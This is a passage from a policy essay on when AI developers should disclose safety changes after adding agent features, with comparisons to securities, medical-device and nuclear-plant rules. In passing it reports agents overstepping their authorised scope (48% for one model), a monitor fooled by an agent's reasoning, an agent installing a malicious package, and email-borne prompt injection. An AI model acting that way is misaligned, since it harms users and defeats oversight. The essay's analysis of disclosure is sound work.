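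Willison found this gap within hours because Anthropic had published the default rules. A test score would not have revealed it so quickly, since a score covers only the attacks the testers thought of. He concluded that he would rather rely on a sandbox with fixed limits than on an AI reviewer, and people who accept Anthropic's numbers could still reasonably agree with him.

Help pages are a problem because companies write them for people who already use the product and can edit them at any time. If a help page shows only "updated 24 days ago", a reader can't find out what the company believed on the day of a launch, as they could from a system card with a change log.

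### Why developers publish or hold back

OpenAI has also given reasons for dropping results other than keeping attack details from attackers. It planned to stop publishing one set of harmful-content tests because its recent models passed nearly all of them. In the GPT-5.4 card, it said it would leave out two tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning until it had fixed their grading. Both decisions are defensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to track a product over time. If a company adds a feature and changes its tests between two cards, readers can't tell which of the two caused a difference in the results.

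OpenAI has also published results that it considered unfinished. It described some of the GPT-5.6 results on attempts to get around the model's refusals as interim, and wrote that it was sharing them for transparency while it improved the test. A developer without a polished evaluation can therefore still publish weak evidence, as long as it labels the evidence properly.

The research post on Auto-review gives a more practical reason for publishing. Trębacz and colleagues expected useful oversight of agents to require adversarial testing and outside scrutiny, and OpenAI made the code for Auto-review public. Outsiders with the skill and time can therefore run their own tests instead of relying on OpenAI's, which is more than most system cards offer.

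Both companies were promoting their own products, too. Anthropic and OpenAI each presented their automatic reviewer as an alternative to a mode in which the agent acts with no checks, a comparison that favors the reviewer. But Anthropic also wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. A disclosure that compared the reviewer only with having no checks would have been accurate but would still have misled careful users.

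OpenAI relied on an existing card for some of its "Pro" settings, on the grounds that they use the same underlying model. That reason would be harder to use for the features in the second table, because most of them change what the agent can access or who checks it.

### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of what developers publish about agents. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, found mostly with the help of AI research tools, and kept 30. Each agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, change something in the outside world, and handle varied tasks. It also had to be available to the public, be usable without programming knowledge, and show some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion or 10,000 searches for the product.

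Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, and a second person checked every entry. Eight of the fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. This share was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their workflows, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat-based agents at 44%.

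Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only four (ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card specific to the agent. Five disclosed any internal safety results, and the researchers could document outside testing for three, while nine reported scores on tests of ability. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, the same four were the only ones with published safety evaluations of the agent, according to *Further Details* on the project's website.

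In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argued that developers often "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the underlying language model while disclosing little about the agents built on it. Published documents, at least, support his claim, since fifteen of the agents had some connection to a company safety framework but only four had a card of their own.

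Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own card, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that only two, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card. They probably used a stricter definition for the lower count, excluding documents that are mainly about a model but have a section on the agent. The lower count reduces the share of agents with their own card from 13% to 7%.

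The Index doesn't separate agents launched with new weights from those built on existing ones, so its findings aren't direct evidence about unchanged models. ChatGPT agent, one of the four successes, had a new model. The Index also doesn't show how long after a launch each document appeared. It stops at December 31, 2025, so it excludes both automatic reviewers and the dots appendix. It also leaves out specialised products, such as agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents, and anything companies use internally.

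Many of the products in the Index come from companies that don't train their own models, which makes the missing documents harder to interpret. Perplexity or the business software company HubSpot can test its own agent but may not know how the model's developer trained or tested the model. The developer, in turn, can't see every tool its customers connect. A system card for the model and a security certificate for the product can both be accurate even if nobody has tested the model and product together.

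Staufer and colleagues marked a field "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist, and "None found" when their search came up empty. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four agents. A company that didn't reply may have had nothing to add, or may have had tests it didn't want to discuss.

HubSpot discloses that an outside firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it doesn't publish the method or the results, so customers can't tell whether the agents passed.

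## How large a change in risk should require disclosure

Companies change their products too often for anyone to want to read about every change, so a disclosure rule should cover only material changes, meaning those important enough to affect someone's decision. To apply this rule, a company has to know whose decisions count.

### Whose decision could change

A user decides whether to turn a feature on and what work to give it. Someone who plans to leave a coding agent unattended overnight would want to know that Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent overstepped. A business customer makes similar decisions for all its employees and also chooses which accounts the agent can reach. A regulator decides whether to request records or open an investigation. An outside researcher decides what to test and whether to warn people about the results.

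The same change can matter to one of these readers and not to another. The extra computation in a Pro setting is unimportant to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but a researcher who tracks dangerous biological abilities would want to know about it. Access to a company's payment system would matter to the spreadsheet user but not to the researcher. A change should therefore count as material if it would probably matter to at least one of the four. Because researchers are interested in almost any change, though, for them it should count only if it would probably affect a practical decision, such as whether to run a test.

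Many of the people an agent harms never chose to use it. For example, the owners of the fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package had no decision to make based on Anthropic's tests. Regulators and researchers are the readers most likely to act on such people's behalf, which is a good reason not to define materiality only by what matters to customers.

### Shareholders and the "total mix"

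American securities law takes its definition of a material fact from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the document the companies sent out before the vote omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board and that an investment bank had valued part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit, when the market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

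The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this bar too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, although the fact need not have changed the vote. In other words, the fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". A test for AI features would have the same flaw as the "might" standard if it covered any change that *could* affect a reader's decision, because almost any change could sway somebody.

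Because the test considers the total mix of information, the answer depends on what readers already know. The Court did not think the chairman's job was clearly material, since the document already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on a board of ten. Had the companies left out those facts, the Court wrote, the document would have been misleading as a matter of law. An AI developer's equivalent document is its last system card. Adding memory to the product changes the mix very little if the card includes tests with memory switched on, but changes it a lot if the card lists the absence of memory as a protection, as the ChatGPT agent card did.

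In *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had publicly denied it was discussing a merger when it was. The Court held that the importance of talks about a merger that may never happen depends on both the probability of the merger and its significance to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a summary of the case, describes this as multiplying one by the other, but multiplication can mislead when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Expected damage rises by only $20,000 a year, which a large company would consider trivial, but a regulator would want to know that a disaster had become three times as likely.

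Developers also can't dismiss evidence just because the numbers are small. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of harm from its product were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents were too few to establish a rate, but they led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk.

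Securities law is a poor guide to when a company that has published nothing must start disclosing, because both TSC and Basic had already made the statements at issue. The cases are more useful for deciding whether an existing system card has become misleading. They also define importance from an investor's point of view. A $2 million loss is immaterial to investors in a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt the customer whose agent caused it.

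### Software in medical devices

Many medical device makers must file a 510(k) with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a product. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives nonbinding advice on when a software change to an existing device requires another one. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the 2016 draft made a new filing likely if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, require a new measure to control risk, or affect how the device works clinically. A change that only strengthened cybersecurity usually wouldn't need one. Dunning's *FDA Updating Guidance on 510(k) Submissions for Product Software Changes* describes the choice as one between a new filing and internal documentation, so a maker that doesn't file must still keep a record.

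An AI developer that followed this approach would look for new hazards before it looked at test scores. Giving the same model access to payments creates a hazardous situation that doesn't exist in a chat window. Asking about new risk controls is also useful, because the company's own behaviour is evidence. If engineers wouldn't launch a feature without building a new safeguard, the feature probably changed the risk. By that standard, auto mode would need a filing no matter how well its reviewing model performed.

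Since the end of 2022, US law has also let device makers clear some changes with the FDA in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another filing, as long as it follows the plan.

OpenAI could have done something similar in July 2025, when it said it might later reconsider its decisions on memory and network access for ChatGPT agent. It could have named the attacks it would test before making any change and the results it would need. A short note with the results would then have been enough on the day the change launched.

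The comparison is weaker in two respects. Reviewers can judge a change to a medical device against its stated intended use, but people use a general agent for tasks as different as booking hotels and repairing databases. A 510(k) is also part of getting permission to sell a device, while a system card only informs people, so the trigger for publishing a card can be more sensitive without burdening the company as much.

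### Changes to a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants have a more detailed test, set out in the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR). An operator can change its plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change affects certain licence conditions or meets any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment failures, or the consequences of either. The other four cover new types of accident, failures with new results, weaker limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and new methods of analysis. The operator compares each change with its plant's safety analysis report.

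Until 1999, the rule covered any change that "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) says that strict readings of this wording had burdened the industry "with no clear safety benefits". The Supreme Court had rejected "might" for much the same reason.

The NRC also tied the meaning of "minimal" to how close a plant is to its limits. Without approval, the calculated radiation dose from an accident can rise by up to 10% of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit, provided it stays within a separate guideline. If the dose is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300, a rise to 29 is acceptable. If the dose in the control room is 4 rem and the limit is 5, a rise to 4.5 needs approval, because the allowance is only 0.1. The same formula could be applied to a dangerous-capability test where concern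 begins at 80%. A model that scored 40% could then gain four points before its developer had to act, but a model that scored 78% could gain only 0.2 points.

Two of the more specific rules would be demanding for AI companies. According to NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, a reduction in the consequences of an accident can't offset an increase in its likelihood. A developer therefore couldn't justify removing approvals by making file edits easier to undo. A late draft of guidance on the rule from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, requires approval for any change that reduces the "redundancy, diversity, separation, or independence" of safety equipment (NEI 2000). An AI reviewer from the same model family as the agent is less independent of it than a person is, even if it catches more mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos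 5 incident because it accepted the agent's mistaken reasoning.

The criterion on new types of accident would be easier to apply. Connecting an agent to an inbox for the first time makes it possible for a stranger to steal private messages by sending an email. Connecting it to a second email service adds another route to the same accident, and the NRC would not treat that as a new type.

The US rule on changes to nuclear reactors, 10 CFR 50.59, is only a partial model for AI disclosure because it determines when an operator needs permission for a change, not when it must inform the public. A reactor's safety report also lists the accidents the operator has considered and calculates their consequences, while most system cards contain no comparable list. And a reactor stays in one place with trained staff, whereas an AI developer can't see most of the settings in which its agents work. The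 easiest part of the rule to copy is the requirement that operators keep a written evaluation of each change that needs no permission and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

The NRC may soon relax the rule. In July 2026 it proposed letting operators use overall risk figures, such as core damage frequency, to show that an increase in risk is minimal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The commission had declined to allow this in 1999. It was aiming to finish the rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) covers a different rule, the first major reactor rule completed under the same executive order as this proposal. AI developers couldn't easily follow the NRC's example, because they have no agreed equivalent of core damage frequency.

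### Safer tasks, more failures

The figures in this example are invented. An agent does 10,000 tasks a month and 2 in every 1,000 end in a harmful failure, so its users can expect 20 failures a month. The developer then adds an autonomy mode. The agent now fails on only 1 task in 1,000, but it no longer stops to ask questions, and the same users give it 200,000 tasks a month. They can now expect 200 failures a month, ten times as many as before, even though the failure rate has halved. To keep the total at 20, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate by 95%.

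The developer could truthfully advertise the new mode as twice as safe per task, and a user with one task should care about that figure. But a business whose staff now run twenty times as many tasks needs to know the total number of incidents, which will be ten times as high. When the NRC revised its accident criterion in 1999, it replaced "probability" with "frequency" to emphasise that the test is whether accidents happen more often.

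If the extra tasks come from new customers, however, each customer faces half the old risk, and it would be odd to require a safety document just because the product had gained customers. A regulator might still care about total failures, so it would make sense to base the trigger for public disclosure on failures per customer and report the total to the regulator.

### Ten small increases

A trigger also needs a baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product causes 100 incidents a year and the developer makes ten changes, each of which raises the number by 8%. If a rule requires disclosure only for a rise of more than 10% over the previous version, none of the ten changes requires disclosure, even though together they raise the number to about 216 incidents a year (100 × 1.08¹⁰).

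The solution is to measure from the last state the company disclosed. The second change brings the total to about 117, more than 10% above 100, so the company must publish a document. The baseline then becomes 117, and the fourth change requires another document. The table shows the results for several thresholds.

| Threshold and baseline | Documents over ten changes | Largest rise that readers don't know about |
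| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% above the previous version | 0 | 116% |
| 10% above the last disclosed state | 5 | 8% |
| 25% above the last disclosed state | 3 | 17% |
| 50% above the last disclosed state | 1 | 47% |
| 100% above the last disclosed state | 1 | Just under 100% |

The nuclear rule only partly prevents small increases in risk from adding up. Its baseline includes changes that the operator has already made, and the draft industry guidance treats an increase of up to 10% in an accident's frequency as minimal. Several such increases could therefore pass in turn, as long as the accident stayed in the same broad frequency category. The dose rule gives better protection because each change can use only 10% of the remaining margin, which shrinks every time. Ten changes that each used the full allowance would use up about 65% of the original margin.

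Measuring changes in risk from the last disclosed state is also fair to companies that make improvements. Some commenters on the proposed version of the 1999 rule complained to the NRC that an operator that had lowered a dose might need approval to raise it again. An AI developer that disclosed 100 incidents a year, cut them to 70 without disclosing the reduction, and later let them rise to 90 would not need to make a new disclosure, because its published figure would still overstate the risk.

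A 10% threshold is nonetheless too precise for AI products. If a product causes about 100 incidents a year and its risk doesn't change, chance alone will raise the count by at least 10% from one year to the next about a quarter of the time. Doubling is a more realistic threshold for a measured risk, and the draft nuclear guidance also uses it for the likelihood of equipment failures. A doubling threshold would leave some large increases undisclosed, so it should be combined with triggers that don't depend on counting incidents.

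### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Example of a false alarm | Example of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of named features | "Memory" that stores only the user's preferred language | A risky setting that becomes the default |
| A measured gain in capability | One more correct answer on a test, for a model already treated as dangerous | Removal of an approval step |
| A change in exposure or oversight | Read access to a public calendar | More computation for a model just below a dangerous threshold |
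| A failed assumption in the last safety report | A running time slightly longer than the one in the report | A risk that the report never considered |

A list of named features is the easiest trigger to enforce, since anyone can check a launch against it. But lists go out of date, and a company can sometimes avoid disclosure by describing a feature differently. A list written when chatbots first got web browsers might not have mentioned agents that start other agents.

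Capability measurements suit the dangers that company frameworks focus on, and they are the natural trigger for disclosure about a Pro setting. They can be arbitrary near a threshold, as when GPT-5.5 Pro passed a biology baseline by a single answer. They also cannot show added risk when a model already has the top score on a test, or when a feature changes an agent's access but not its knowledge.

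Requiring disclosure when exposure or oversight changes would cover most of the ways in which access, memory and autonomy cause harm. But nearly every new connection increases exposure a little, so this rule would trigger unnecessary disclosures. A company could reduce their number by counting only certain changes, such as letting the AI change data it could previously only read, or going from approval of every action to approval of none.

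A failed assumption is most closely tied to disclosure, because it means something the company told readers is no longer true. But requiring disclosure when an assumption fails also rewards vagueness, since a card that describes no safeguards can never become wrong about them. To prevent this, every card would need a short list of the conditions behind its conclusions, including the tools, memory, permissions, running time and users the company assumed. The EU Code already requires such a list in the Model Report that goes to the regulator, and readers of public cards could use one too.

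No single trigger is good enough, but different triggers can serve different stages. A nuclear operator first screens each change for any adverse effect on a safety function. Under the draft guidance's successor, the size of the effect doesn't matter at this stage. Only changes with an adverse effect get a full evaluation. An AI developer could similarly use a feature list and changes in exposure or oversight to decide what to reassess internally. It would then publish a disclosure if the reassessment found a failed assumption, a doubling of a measured risk since the last disclosure, or a capability gain that could take the system over a threshold.

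A flag from the screen should lead to an internal check, not directly to publication. Suppose a company ships 200 changes a year, of which 10 are material, and the screen catches 8 of those but wrongly flags 10% of the other 190. It would flag 27 changes, and if the company published a document for each, 19 would be unnecessary. Doing 19 unnecessary internal checks a year would be tolerable.

### Matching the document to the change

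A developer has more options than a full system card or silence.

| Response | When it fits | What it should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changelog entry | The published account of risk still holds | The change, its date, and a link to the account that still applies |
| Addendum | An assumption has failed or a measured risk has doubled, but most of the assessment stands | The statements that no longer hold, the new tests and their results, and what remains untested |
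| Full report | The system may have crossed a capability threshold, or most of the assessment no longer applies | A new assessment of the whole system |
| Confidential report | Important details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets | The details, for a regulator, with a public notice that the report exists |

A material feature will usually call for an addendum, which can be very short. If a card lists the absence of memory as a protection, the addendum should state that the product now has memory, whether the agent can read it while visiting websites, and how often attackers extracted information in tests. If the company hasn't run those tests, it should say so.

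The confidential report should accompany a public document, not replace it. A regulator can't choose settings for a business customer, and a customer who doesn't know that a risk has changed has no reason to ask about it.

A company should publish the document before it releases the feature to ordinary users, because they need it when they decide whether to turn the feature on. Urgent security fixes are an exception, since a company that has just discovered an attack should block it before writing about it.

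### What publication costs

Publication helps customers make better decisions. For example, a customer who knows that an automatic reviewer misses some dangerous actions can keep manual approval for a live database. Outsiders can also spot flaws in what a company publishes, as Simon Willison did with auto mode's default rules. Nobody can convincingly estimate the total benefit, because it is hard to tell how often customers change their settings after reading a safety document.

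The burden of filing has caused political trouble before. In 2011, the FDA issued draft guidance on when changed devices need new filings, and manufacturers claimed it would increase the number of filings exponentially. Congress withdrew the draft the next year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The FDA had tried to catch more changes, but its 1997 guidance stayed in place until 2017. Anyone designing a disclosure trigger for AI should consider the risk of a similar backlash.

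The best reply to the cost objection is that a high threshold and short addenda avoid most of the expense. A developer needs to rerun only the tests whose results the feature could change. The volunteer researchers who tested GPT-5.2 Pro spent $6,000, which is very little for OpenAI. Staff time probably costs more than computation, especially for tests that need expert judgement.

Delay can hurt developers more than the expense of disclosure when competitors release new features every few weeks. The NRC makes a similar argument about reactors. Its July proposal, according to Power Magazine, cites the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant, where some of the design changes that needed approval may not have been important to safety. That problem arose under a different rule from 10 CFR 50.59, but it also illustrates the risk of setting a threshold too low.

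Publication can cause less delay than approval, because the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. It can also prepare the document while it finishes the product. In response to comments on its proposed rule, the NRC agreed in 1999 that operators could install equipment at their own risk before the NRC had approved its use, if the installation and testing didn't themselves need approval. An AI developer could likewise test a feature with its own staff while it writes the addendum.

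In *TSC*, the Supreme Court warned that managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". AI developers could do the same to their readers if they faced large penalties for every omission. The Court responded by raising the threshold for disclosure. Graded documents would also help, since most changes would get only a line in a changelog. If an addendum opened with the statements that are no longer true, readers wouldn't have to compare two long cards.

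### Secrets, attackers and company discretion

OpenAI's framework allows it to redact safety information to protect its intellectual property. This is a reasonable concern for a scaffold that took years to develop, but readers need to know what the system can reach, who checks its actions and how it performed in tests, and rarely how the scaffold works. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a company's reasons for secrecy as separate from whether the information was important. A developer should likewise decide whether a change is material before deciding which details to withhold. When a test result would itself reveal a secret to competitors, such as how much a new method helps, a confidential report is the better option for that result.

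A more serious danger is that disclosure can help attackers, a concern both OpenAI and Meta have raised about their system cards. A developer can publish success rates without publishing working attacks, although attackers could still use the rates to choose which product to try first. But attackers can test a product themselves and need only one success, while an ordinary customer can't run 200 attacks on each of 40 scenarios to find out whether a feature is safe. Publishing the rate therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers, except when it points to a specific flaw that the company hasn't fixed. In that case, the company should withhold the details until it fixes the flaw, and warn users to leave the feature off.

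The last objection is about who applies the threshold, and people raise it for opposite reasons. Companies want discretion because their staff understand the product and no list can anticipate every feature. Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation worry that a state can't verify what companies decide. The NRC trusts operators to make the first judgement and is moving towards relying on them more. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the proposed rule as enabling "licensee-led evaluations" of some changes to methods of analysis.

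Nuclear operators, however, have to record their reasons, and inspectors can read them. Under the inspection manual, NRC staff independently review the records of changes that an operator decided didn't need a full evaluation. AI companies that signed the EU Code must give the AI Office records of key decisions on request, but SB 53 creates no routine inspection of this kind. Companies could easily start by saying when they have skipped a full assessment, as Miles Brundage suggested over o3-pro. They could also publish a yearly list of the features they had screened and decided not to report, with a sentence of explanation for each, so that outsiders could learn of these decisions and challenge bad ones.

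## Which features meet the threshold

Eight kinds of feature cover most of what developers add to a model after releasing it. To compare them, suppose a company sells a model both as a chat assistant with web search and as a coding agent that asks permission before every edit and command. The company has signed the EU Code, counts as a large frontier developer in California and follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It already treats the model as High in biology and cybersecurity. Its testers measured the model's capabilities with a good scaffold, a browser and a terminal, but tested its resistance to prompt injection only with web search. The system card describes a product with no memory and no access to users' accounts. The company now adds one feature at a time and offers each to all its customers.

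| Feature | Capability | Exposure | Oversight | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel-reasoning setting | Higher on some tasks | Same | Same | Probably few users, because it costs more |
| Browser control with logged-in accounts | Little change | Strangers' web pages can influence an agent that holds the user's accounts | One approval may cover many clicks | More actions per user |
| Memory across sessions | Little change | Stored private facts, and notes that an attacker planted | Users may not see what the agent stores | One error can affect many sessions |
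| Automatic approval in the coding agent | Little change | Same | A model replaces the person | More unattended work |
| Connectors to outside tools | Little change | The data in each connected service | Same | Many services |
| Longer runs or teams of agents | Higher, mostly on long tasks | Same | People follow fewer of the steps | More actions per request |
| Customer fine-tuning or looser safeguards | Customers may unlock abilities that refusals had blocked | More opportunity for malicious customers | The developer may catch less | Few customers, but possibly many altered versions |
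| New colours and icons | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The next table applies the rules to these features. Its verdicts, like all later ones in this discussion, apply published wording to an invented company and are not official rulings. OpenAI's scope clause leads to an internal assessment, Measure 7.6 to an updated report for the EU AI Office, and SB 53 to a public report. The last column shows whether the change would matter to a reader, based on the probability and size of the harm.

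| Feature | OpenAI's scope clause | EU Measure 7.6 | SB 53, narrow reading | SB 53, broad reading | Probability and magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel reasoning | Only near a threshold | Likely, unless the original tests used similar computation | No | Possible | Material near a threshold |
| Browser with accounts | If the safeguards relied on limited access | Likely | No | Likely | Material |
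| Memory | If the safeguards relied on its absence | Possible | No | Possible | Material if the agent reads strangers' text |
| Automatic approval | If the safeguards relied on a person | Possible | No | Likely | Material |
| Connectors | Unlikely for office software | Possible | No | Possible | Material if data can leave or change |
| Longer runs or teams | Likely if the gain is large | Likely | No | Likely | Material |
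| Fine-tuning or looser safeguards | Likely | Likely | Disputed for fine-tuning, no for a looser filter | Likely | Material |
| Colours and icons | No | No | No | No | Not material |

The verdicts in the first column use the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August.

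Browser control is one of the easier cases. The company tested prompt injection only with web search, so it has no results for an agent that can act in a user's accounts. It should test that agent and publish the results in an addendum. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* describes how OpenAI did similar work for a product that browses the web. It tested the added risks of browsing, strengthened protections for personal information published online and trained the model to resist malicious instructions.

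A connector's risk depends on what it connects to as well as its permissions. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers a model that, once connected to the right tools and equipment, can make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human intervention. A connector to an automated laboratory therefore needs a much closer look than one to a calendar. The original assessment may cover part of this risk, since OpenAI says its biology tests include using tools directly, for example to order materials online.

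Longer runs and teams of agents need different tests. AISI's results on hacking tasks suggest that longer runs can greatly increase capability, so a developer that raises the limit on run length should rerun its capability tests at the new limit. For teams, it should also test whether agents neglect safety when each does only part of the job. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on unintended communication between agents, which a developer could build on when it launches a team mode.

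The cosmetic redesign is included for comparison and does not meet the threshold for disclosure. But if it also preselects "always allow" in the approval window, it changes oversight, and the company should treat it like a change to its approval rules.

### A parallel setting near a threshold

Parallel reasoning is hard to judge because the same feature can be trivial on one model and important on another. Suppose that concern begins at a score of 80% and parallel reasoning adds 7 points, about what GPT-5.5 Pro gained in biochemistry. A changelog entry is enough for a model that rises from 40% to 47%, but if a model rises from 76% to 83%, the company needs to investigate and publish the result.

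The company can choose which tests to rerun by estimating the largest plausible gain in score. If that gain is 15 points, it should rerun every test on which the model scored 65% or more, and say that it did not rerun the others.

How the company scored its original tests also matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' methods and describes one developer that used three. For multiple-choice biology questions, the developer took the consensus of 32 answers. For hacking challenges, it counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. For self-improvement, it often allowed only one attempt.

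If that developer later sold a setting that makes ten attempts and picks one, its hacking results would already cover the setting, as long as each attempt used no more computation than before. The hacking tests counted success on any of 12 attempts, which is easier to achieve than success on one answer chosen from ten. The biology results would cover the setting roughly, and the self-improvement results wouldn't cover it. A claim that the developer tested the model with parallel computation could therefore be true for one kind of danger and false for another.

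Outsiders can estimate the gain too. A reader commenting on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, the post that criticised GPT-5.4 Pro, suggested comparing the standard model alone with the same model in a homemade parallel scaffold. Each attempt would include a summary of its reasoning, so the model choosing among them could judge more than the final answers. The result would only approximate OpenAI's setting, but it would help show whether the gain is closer to 1 point or 15.

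Thresholds are less useful for a model that has already reached the highest one. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework has no level above Critical, so a stronger parallel setting can't move Astra past another cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI would instead have to check whether its safeguards still work, for example whether its monitors detect an attack split across several attempts that each look harmless.

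The invented company would probably publish a short addendum if any result were close to a threshold, and otherwise a changelog entry naming the tests it relied on. Measure 7.6 would require it to consider the extra computation even if it published nothing. On the narrow reading of SB 53, it would not have to produce a report even for the model that went from 76% to 83%, which is a strong reason not to use that reading as the standard for good disclosure.

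### Automatic approval that makes the average safer

Automatic approval is a difficult case because it can reduce harm overall while increasing it for some customers. Suppose the invented company's reviewer misses 17% of the agent's oversteps, as Anthropic's did. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that one customer reads every request and misses 5%, while another clicks through quickly and misses 70%.

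| Customer | Oversteps that get through with manual approval, per 100 | With automatic approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 5 | 17 |
| Hurried | 70 | 17 |
| Average, with equal numbers of both | 37.5 | 17 |

The company could truthfully announce that it had cut the average risk by more than half. But the risk to careful customers would have more than tripled, giving them good reason to keep manual approval. The company should therefore publish an addendum, which a trigger based only on average risk would not require.

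Automatic approval can also concentrate failures. Suppose that 1,000 customers face the same new attack. If each customer has a different person reviewing it, and each reviewer independently has a 17% chance of missing it, about 170 customers are hit, and the number almost never exceeds 250. If copies of one reviewing model all make the same decision, there is a 17% chance that all 1,000 are hit and an 83% chance that none are. The expected number is 170 in both cases, but the second arrangement makes a very large incident possible. Real reviewers are somewhere between these two cases, since copies of a model can see different information and people often fall for the same tricks.

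This affects the EU verdict. The company could argue that its case for accepting the risk still holds because the reviewer is better than the average person. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. For large-scale attacks, the company would also need evidence about how often one attack defeats the reviewer everywhere, which a lower average error rate doesn't provide.

When a company makes automatic approval the default, the only change is that users no longer have to choose it. This could still come under Measure 7.6, which covers material changes in how people use a model. It fits SB 53 less well, even on the broad reading, because the company hasn't added anything to the system. But customers who never looked for the setting are the most likely to be surprised by it, so the company should tell them what the tests found before it switches them over.

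The addendum should also name the model the company tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. A customer who uses automatic approval with an older model therefore can't rely on a newer model's results, even if the approval software is identical.

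### Customers who change the weights

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer upload examples, train an altered copy of the model on the developer's computers, and use that copy through the developer's service. The developer's own weights stay fixed, but some altered copies may no longer refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's scope clause names fine-tuning access, so this feature fairly clearly meets the threshold for a model already at High, though the case is weaker for a less capable model. According to a footnote in the framework, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from a model below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. The same reasoning suggests that a developer could open fine-tuning on a small, weak model after only an internal check.

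California law is harder to apply. The essay *More on SB 53*, published before the law passed, asked whose modifications count. It argued that the original developer may not know about outsiders' changes, and may be unable to get the information even if it does. It proposed adding a sentence to clarify that modifications by unaffiliated companies create no new duty for the original developer. The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, contains no such sentence.

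The enacted text ties the report to deployment, which includes making a model available to a third party for "modification". This suggests treating fine-tuning as two events. When the company opens a fine-tuning service, it offers the same model for a new purpose, and no modified version exists. When it later hosts a customer's altered copy and makes it available to that customer, it arguably deploys a modified version, even on the narrow reading. If the customer has removed the model's refusals, the modification could well be substantial.

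The company would reply that the customer chose the change. It could add that a strict reading would be unworkable, since 5,000 customers could mean 5,000 reports, most of them about models that had learned a firm's writing style. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

The customer's own computation would usually fall below the law's threshold, so the customer is unlikely to become a frontier developer itself. A reader of the essay objected in a comment that the law also counts the original training run when it measures a modified model, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used".

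One public report on the fine-tuning service would be better than thousands of reports or none. It should explain how dangerous a fine-tuned copy the company's testers could make, how the company screens training examples and finished copies, and who can use the service. The tests should match the access customers have. For example, if customers can download their copies, the company can't monitor those copies or switch them off, so tests of its hosted safeguards are of little use.

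Loosening a filter doesn't create an altered copy of the model, so the narrow reading of SB 53 wouldn't require a report. The EU Code is stricter. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "model" generally includes a company's most advanced versions with "limited or no" safeguards as well as its widely used versions. A company therefore couldn't assess only the well-protected version that most customers have if it gives a few customers a less protected one.

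### Changing one fact at a time

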